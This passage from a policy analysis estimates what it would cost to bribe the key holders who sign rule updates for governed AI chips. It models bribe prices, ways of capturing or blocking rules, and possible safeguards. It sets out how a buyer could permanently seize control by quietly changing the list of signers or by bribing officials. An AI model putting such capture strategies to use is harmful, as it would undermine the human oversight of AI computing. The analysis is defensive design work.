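A rival may not get a chance to respond. An ordinary vote has a known date, but key holders can sign at different times. Unless they agree on a timetable, a buyer could collect nine signatures over several weeks and wait for the tenth. The rival might learn of the purchase only when the update appeared, and by then the update would be valid.

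Blocking a rule gives a rival more time to win holders back. A buyer who has paid six holders to refuse has to keep all six, because the rival needs only one of them to pass the rule. The refusers' price should therefore rise with each new attempt to pass it.

### A purchase that can last

A state that buys nine votes on the Security Council gets one resolution. It can't use those votes to change the Council's membership or voting rule, because that takes an amendment to the UN Charter, which two-thirds of all UN members must ratify, including the Council's five permanent members.

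Petrie and Aarne's flexHEG design allows an update to change which parties can approve later updates and how many signatures those updates need. A buyer with ten of the 15 signatures for one day could replace the list of 15 signers with a single key of its own, and would then never need to buy another signature.

The other five holders could not extend the old rules, because an extension needs eight signatures. They could refuse to install the new update, but their chips would then lock or fall back on the baseline ruleset when the old rules expired.

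States that can make chips could still leave the system by producing new ones without guarantee processors. But Petrie and Aarne cite an estimate that a new generation of AI chips takes 2.7 to 3.9 years from launch to make the previous one useless for frontier development. Even if replacement chips were ready at once, the buyer might have around three years of influence over much of the world's advanced computing.

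This changes the comparison with the Council in two ways. A single payment of $950 million, spread over three years, is about $320 million a year, so control is cheaper than the annual figure suggests. But holders who understand the risk should ask for much more, because by signing they would give up every future vote as well as the present one. A member that normally expected to earn $95 million a year from its vote would lose that income too.

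The danger is greatest if the holders do not understand what they are signing. Software updates are long and technical, and a few lines in one could change the list of signers. A holder might sell its signature for a low price because the change looked minor.

An official with access to the key could do the same damage for a fraction of the price. Bribing ten officials would cost $18 million if each took the $1.8 million alleged in Ashe's case. A government that discovered the bribe could dismiss the official, but the signature would still be mathematically valid, and chips that had installed the update would keep running it. Whether one official could sign alone would depend on how each state stored its key.

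### Payment in computing power

The observed payments were mostly aid, loans and cash. Someone trying to buy influence over AI rules might have something the key holders want more, such as chips, computing time or access to advanced models.

The Council price of $95 million would buy 3,800 chips at $25,000 each. Paying ten key holders that much in chips would take 38,000 chips, or about 0.2 percent of the world's frontier stock. A large AI company could lend that many without buying new ones, and the loan would cost it little when it had spare capacity. The recipients might value the loan at far more than its cost if export controls or shortages kept them from getting chips any other way.

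A donor could also easily pass off a payment in computing power as aid. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) proposes that development banks and other funds subsidise pilot programmes using governed chips in health systems, agricultural advice and schools, to persuade countries to adopt the chips. It does not suggest paying for votes, but the programme would create a new kind of aid, which donors could steer towards friendly key holders just as large shareholders seem to have steered World Bank loans.

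FlexHEG could make such payments more precise. Petrie and colleagues describe how a developer could give another state permanent, private access to a model on particular chips, without letting that state copy or modify it. This would be like cash paid in advance, because the developer could not take it back after a hostile vote. Access under a licence renewed every few months would be more like annual aid. As with aid, a supplier would save resources by cutting off a government that refused to sign, so the threat to do so would be credible.

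It would sometimes be hard to tell whether such a deal was vote buying. Suppose a proposed rule would prevent countries from training their own large models. Giving every country bound by the rule access to someone else's models would be compensation, but giving it only to the key holders that signed would look much more like vote buying.

Aarne and Petrie consider a side payment of this general kind at an earlier stage, when states decide whether to join. A leading AI state with an 80 percent chance of winning a race would, on the values in their example, expect

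1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.08

from racing, compared with 1 from an equal agreement. It would stay out. The lagging state could bring it in with concessions worth a little more than 0.08, or 8 percent of what the agreement is worth to the leader. Such a payment could leave both states better off and reduce the risk of a catastrophe, so a ban on all side payments might prevent the agreement from existing at all.

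## Making key holders harder to buy

A ban on all side payments might prevent an agreement on AI chips, so its designers would need protections that still allow ordinary bargaining. They can do little about the decision loss (L), because it depends on how harmful the proposed rule is. But they can raise the vote cost (c), force a buyer to compensate holders in full, and make secret deals harder to carry out, though most of these changes make something else worse.

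### Thresholds and vetoes

Raising the threshold by one signature may increase the price a little or a lot, depending on how many holders refuse all offers. Suppose each holder in the 10-of-15 body has an L of $1 billion and a c of $50 million. A buyer using pivotal bribes pays $550 million for a new rule, and would pay $600 million if the threshold were 11. But if four holders refuse all offers, the same increase in the threshold raises the price from $550 million to $11.55 billion, because the buyer then needs all 11 remaining holders. Each of them is pivotal and wants compensation for L as well as c.

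This follows from Dal Bó's result that if a fraction f of a committee is incorruptible, a threshold of 1 − f is enough to prevent cheap capture, without requiring unanimity. But f is hard to know. If the designers count on four honest holders and there are only three, capture costs $600 million.

Legislatures often require more support for some proposals than for others. Leaders in the US Congress can send a bill through one committee or two, and each extra committee gives opponents another chance to stop it. Dal Bó cites an estimate that changing US law effectively takes about 60 percent support. Key holders could likewise require eight signatures for repairs to the software, ten for a new rule and 13 for a change to the list of signers. A buyer would then try to pass off a large change as a repair, so the chips would have to enforce the categories.

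Aarne and Petrie warn that rules about future rules are technically difficult. For example, it is hard to define precisely when a rule disadvantages a particular state. A separate threshold for the list of signers is a much narrower restriction, so it should be easier to build.

With a higher threshold, a briber needs fewer refusals to block a change. If changing the list of holders takes 13 of 15 signatures, three refusals can keep a corrupt holder on it, and losing three keys would freeze it permanently. *ETHTID* (2021), a design for a council that jointly guards a secret key, has the same trade-off because a high threshold makes bribery harder but lets fewer members drop out before the key is lost.

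Extension votes and a baseline ruleset limit the damage from a blocked rule but don't unblock it. Aarne and Petrie think a baseline would also make states more willing to give up a veto, because a state that disliked a new rule could let its chips revert to the baseline. They doubt this would satisfy a major power, which would not accept being shut out of frontier AI research indefinitely.

Another approach is to limit what the keys can do, so that there is less reason to buy key holders. If chips only verified claims about their use and enforced nothing, a buyer could not use the keys to restrict anyone, but governments would have to respond to violations themselves. Aarne and Petrie also describe a "ratchet", under which rules can only become more permissive. This would prevent anyone from buying tighter restrictions on chip owners, but it would not stop an AI company from paying for looser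 ones.

### Choosing the holders

It is unclear whether adding key holders helps. Decentralized autonomous organizations (DAOs), online groups whose members usually vote with digital tokens, face the same question. *DAO Decentralization* (2023) argues that bribery becomes more expensive as control spreads. *SoK* (2024), a survey of attacks on DAOs, points out that bribery can also become cheaper, because members with few tokens have little to lose and little influence on the result. A buyer facing more holders makes more payments, but each may be smaller. In the earlier example based on Louis-Sidois and Musolff's model, doubling both the committee's size and its threshold raised the price by only 43 percent.

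A few reliable holders protect the keys better than many unknown ones. But each holder in a small body has more power to obstruct, and the states left out have less reason to cooperate.

*Collusion-Proof Vote Buying* recommends combining a high threshold with members from different backgrounds. It finds that diversity alone has no clear effect, and in the 10-of-15 body it could help the buyer. A buyer using simple bribes might have to pay $10 billion if every holder had the same known loss of $1 billion, but only $4.3 billion in the earlier example, where losses varied and each holder knew only its own. Holders could reduce this uncertainty by telling one another how much a rule would hurt them, but a holder hoping for a large bribe would have reason to exaggerate.

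A simpler argument for diversity is that if ten holders all depend on one donor, that donor may be able to influence all ten at once.

The whaling commission shows the danger of letting states join easily. If any state could become a key holder and the threshold stayed at ten, a buyer could recruit ten new members and pass any rule without approaching the original 15. A threshold of two-thirds of all members would be safer, since the buyer would need 30 recruits to pass a rule without the original members' votes, but eight recruits could still block one. Membership should therefore be closed, or new members should need the approval of most existing ones.

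The dates when elected members join and leave the Security Council are publicly known, so a donor knows when to start paying and when it can stop. But short terms also limit how long a buyer can benefit from a friendly member.

Rotation is riskier for chip keys than for Council seats because every change of holder requires an update to the list of signers, the most valuable thing a buyer could alter. If the list changed every year, fewer people might notice a harmful edit. A former holder's key would also remain valid on any chip that had not installed the new list. Long terms therefore seem safer.

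An organization could also let holders with fixed terms stand for re-election immediately, which elected Council members can't do. A holder that wanted another term would need to keep the approval of the states that elected it, which would raise c. But a buyer could also build a longer relationship with a holder that was re-elected.

### Open and secret signatures

Secrecy would be a very strong protection if it worked. A buyer that could see only the result would have to pay at least k × L, or $10 billion for ten holders, compared with $550 million for pivotal bribes under open voting.

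A digital signature is designed to prove who signed. A voter who casts an unmarked paper ballot has nothing to show a buyer afterwards, but a key holder can sign an update and send the buyer the signature, which anyone with the public key can check. The buyer would then know how the holder voted, while the holder's own citizens might not. Dal Bó notes that if a buyer can spy on a secret ballot, open voting is strictly better, because it gives constituents the same information as the buyer.

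Cryptographers have developed several ways to control who learns which key holders signed. In *Threshold Signatures with Private Accountability*, Boneh and Komlo distinguish two existing kinds of joint signature. A private one reveals neither the signers nor how many had to sign, while an accountable one identifies everyone who signed. In their example, a bank transfer needs approval from three of five executives, and the bank wants to know which three approved a fraudulent transfer. The proposed AI chips would use the simplest accountable method, collecting a separate signature from each holder.

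Boneh and Komlo's own scheme combines the two. The public can't identify the signers, but somebody with a secret tracing key can. Several parties could share the tracing key so that none could use it alone. Li and colleagues (2024), in *Decentralized Threshold Signatures with Dynamically Private Accountability*, object that the scheme is centralised and assumes that the parties running it are honest. Even if they were honest, hiding the signers' names from the public would not stop a key holder from showing the buyer its contribution.

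Giving some states more votes than others makes secrecy harder still. If three states have six, five and four votes, a published total of ten can only mean that the first and third voted yes. *B-Privacy* (2025) measures this kind of leak by how much it lowers the cost of bribery. Publishing every ballot allows perfectly targeted bribes, while publishing only the winner gives strong privacy. As a compromise, the paper proposes slightly altering the published totals. This would suit an online election better than an AI chip, which must verify that enough holders signed.

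Open signatures are therefore the better choice for chip keys. They raise c only if citizens understand what their government has signed, so each update should come with a plain explanation and a review by outside experts. Otherwise a government could sell its signature in public without anybody objecting.

Open signatures also make it easier to bribe key holders. *SoK* describes how buyers of DAO votes can use smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that hold money and release it when certain conditions are met. Such a program can check for a public signature, so a key holder would no longer need to trust the buyer to pay. *DAO Decentralization* also warns of "Dark DAOs", hidden vote-buying cartels whose members look like ordinary voters.

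But such a contract can pay out only money it already holds. To promise 11 holders full compensation of $1.05 billion each, a buyer would have to lock up $11.55 billion, even if it expected to spend only $550 million. This would exclude many buyers. A government would also struggle to explain an anonymous payment into its treasury, though a corrupt official would not need to.

### Rewards for reporting collusion

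A pivotal bribe makes each member better off accepting, whatever the others do. Designers can use the same kind of incentive against colluders. *Rational Threshold Cryptosystems* (Yakira, Grayevsky and Asayag, 2019) describes a scheme in which everyone who shares a secret key pays a deposit. If some of them collude and one reports it, the reporter gets a reward and all the others lose their deposits. Each colluder then does best by reporting first, so nobody should want to collude.

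Colluders can respond by paying their own deposits into a second contract, which punishes them if anybody reports. Kelkar, Ganesh and colleagues (2025) call this "smart collusion" in *Breaking Omertà* and prove that no reporting scheme can withstand it if the colluders' deposits are large enough, even if reports are anonymous and identify every colluder.

The good news is that the colluders may need much larger deposits. If t members have to collude and each has paid an official deposit of D, the best scheme that Kelkar and colleagues found holds until every colluder who could report puts up about

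(t − 1) × D.

With ten colluders and official deposits of $1 billion, that is about $9 billion each. They also prove that no scheme can do much better.

One of Kelkar and colleagues' applications closely resembles the chip keys. A group of servers produces joint signatures for customers and records every request in a public log. If a customer has a valid signature for something that isn't in the log, the servers must have produced it in secret, and the customer can prove this without revealing its identity. In the chip system, an engineer who found that a data centre was running on a secretly signed extension of the old rules could claim a reward for reporting it. The log would have to reveal enough about each update to make such proof possible, because Kelkar and colleagues show that it is impossible if the entries reveal nothing about what was signed.

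A buyer might pay the witnesses to stay silent. *Resilient Alerting Protocols for Blockchains* (2026) counters this by arranging rewards so that if some participants fail to raise an alarm, others gain by raising it. This works best when many people can see the violation.

These schemes can expose a hidden signature but not a payment for one made openly, because a signature looks the same whether the holder sold it or gave it freely. An informer would need bank records, messages or testimony to prove a sale, and somebody would have to judge that evidence.

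### Rules about money

Holders and donors could agree to publish all transfers between them, including loans, chips and computing time. This would raise c by making suspicious payments easier to notice. But the evidence from whaling is only mildly encouraging. When Japan's government disclosed its fisheries aid to three allies in 2006, the figures led to accusations but did not show that the aid had conditions.

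Publishing offers before a vote could help a buyer, because each holder would see that the others had offers too. In the earlier example, that knowledge cuts the price from $20 billion to $4.3 billion. Publishing them after the vote avoids this, but then a rival learns about the purchase too late to respond.

A freeze on new aid would go further. Each donor would keep its aid to a holder at the average for the years before the holder's term, and should not be able to threaten cuts. A freeze doesn't change L or c, but it forces the buyer to use less convenient forms of payment. If a disguised payment is worth only half as much to the holder as it costs the buyer, the price of a vote doubles.

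The freeze would have to last longer than the term. Kuziemko and Werker's estimates for the Security Council show increases in US aid totaling 249 percentage points across the election year, the term and the next two years. The two years of the term account for 159 of those points, or 64 percent. The increase in the election year was statistically significant, but the increases after the term were not. Japan's aid to new whaling allies also kept rising for two years after they joined its side.

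A freeze on bilateral aid would also have to cover World Bank funding and IMF loan conditions, because donors could use those instead. The freeze could hurt a poor country that needed more help for ordinary reasons. An exception for disasters would be sensible, but a broad exception for "development needs" would allow almost any payment.

Paying the holders would give them something to lose. Suppose each earned $95 million a year for ten years, and a holder that sold its signature in the first year had a 20 percent chance of being caught and losing it all. That would add $190 million to c. But paying 15 holders would cost about $1.4 billion a year, and most of them might never have sold their signatures anyway.

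Bonds would be cheaper. If each holder deposited $1 billion and a seller had the same 20 percent chance of losing it, c would rise by $200 million, and an honest holder would give up only what the money could have earned elsewhere. Poor states might need smaller bonds or a loan. In Dal Bó's version of such a pact, members fine anyone who votes for the buyer's proposal. Key holders couldn't copy that directly, because it would also punish honest support for a good rule, so they would have to make forfeiture depend on proof that the holder took a payment.

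### Custody, logs and delays

Bribing officials may be much cheaper than bribing their governments, so no official should be able to sign alone. Each state could divide its key among five custodians and require three of them to sign. Prosecutors alleged that John Ashe took $1.3 million, or about $1.8 million in 2026 dollars. At that price, a buyer of ten states' signatures would need to bribe 30 officials for $54 million, instead of ten for $18 million. Requiring all five custodians to sign would raise this to 50 officials and $90 million, but a buyer who wanted to block a rule could then disable a state's key by bribing just one custodian.

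Custodians are most useful if they answer to different institutions, such as a ministry, a court and the parliament. They still might not stop a government from selling the state's signature. Aarne and Petrie consider splitting a state's votes among independent representatives, but expect states to make those representatives vote as a bloc.

Custodians could also secretly combine their shares of the key. *Secret Sharing with Snitching* (Dziembowski, Faust and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to split a secret so that if a group reconstructs it illegally, at least one member can get proof against the others. The others can then lose a deposit or, if they have no deposit, their reputation. But the method fails if one party, such as a government that commands its custodians, controls enough shares to reconstruct the secret by itself.

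The state's key could itself be kept in a secure device. Aarne and Petrie suggest a guarantee processor that gives each signature a serial number or time stamp and refuses to sign two conflicting updates. This would prevent a holder from openly signing a strict new rule while secretly extending the old one. They leave the details to further research.

Numbering signatures would work well with a public log. If a holder's published signatures were numbers 41 and 43, anyone could see that number 42 was missing. Chips could also report which version of the rules they were running. That wouldn't catch everything, because an owner could claim that some chips had been lost in transit and run them in a secret data centre.

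A complete log also helps a buyer who wants to block a rule, because it shows which holders kept their promise not to sign. Without the log, a refusal is hard to confirm.

A delay before a rule takes effect would give a rival buyer, a journalist or an opposition party time to react. Because a holder can't take back a digital signature, the chips would need two rounds of signing, with ten holders signing a proposal and ten signing again 30 days later. The buyer would need to keep its coalition together for the month. By Groseclose and Snyder's formula, a rival willing to spend $5 billion raises the price of a new rule from $550 million to $13.25 billion.

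The 30-day wait would also give opponents of a good rule time to pay key holders to refuse it. Waiting is also dangerous when the software has a serious flaw. Aarne and Petrie suggest that early versions might expire after about a month so that holders could fix bugs quickly, which would leave no room for a 30-day wait. Repairs would need a faster route, and the chips would have to prevent anyone from using it to change the rules or the signers.

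### The 10-of-15 body with these protections

The strongest combination probably starts with a closed list of 15 key holders, at least five of which are very unlikely to sell. New rules would need ten signatures, followed by a second round of signatures after 30 days. Extensions would need eight signatures, and changes to the list would need 13. Every signature would be public and come from a numbered device that several custodians control. Each holder would post a $1 billion bond, and donors would keep their aid steady.

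The table adds three of these protections one at a time, with L set at $1 billion, c at $50 million before the bonds, and the chance that a seller loses its bond at 20 percent.

| Protection | Price of a new rule |
|---|---|
| none beyond the ten-signature threshold | $550 million |
| bonds | $2.75 billion |
| bonds and five holders that refuse every offer | $12.5 billion |
| the same, with a delay in which a rival can spend $5 billion | at least $52.5 billion |

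If five holders refused, a buyer could not change the list of signers at any price. This would prevent the most dangerous purchase, in which a buyer pays once and keeps control.

Blocking a rule remains much cheaper, partly because it takes only six refusals. A refusal is also easy to defend as honest disagreement, so the chance of proving a sale might be only 5 percent. The vote cost would then be $100 million, and a buyer could use pivotal bribes to get seven refusals for $700 million. Eight holders could keep the old rules running, but that would not help if the blocked rule was an urgent limit on a dangerous kind of AI training.

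These safeguards would also fail to stop threats. A state that gives in to a threatened tariff receives no money, so there is nothing to disclose and no payment to prove. An aid freeze removes one kind of threat, but a buyer could still threaten tariffs, visa restrictions or loss of access to chips. Somebody also has to decide when a holder forfeits its bond, and if a panel decides by vote, a buyer could try to bribe its members.

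Much of the protection depends on the five reliable holders staying reliable. If just one of them elected a government willing to sell, a buyer without a rival could again use pivotal bribes, and the price of a new rule would fall from $12.5 billion to $2.75 billion.
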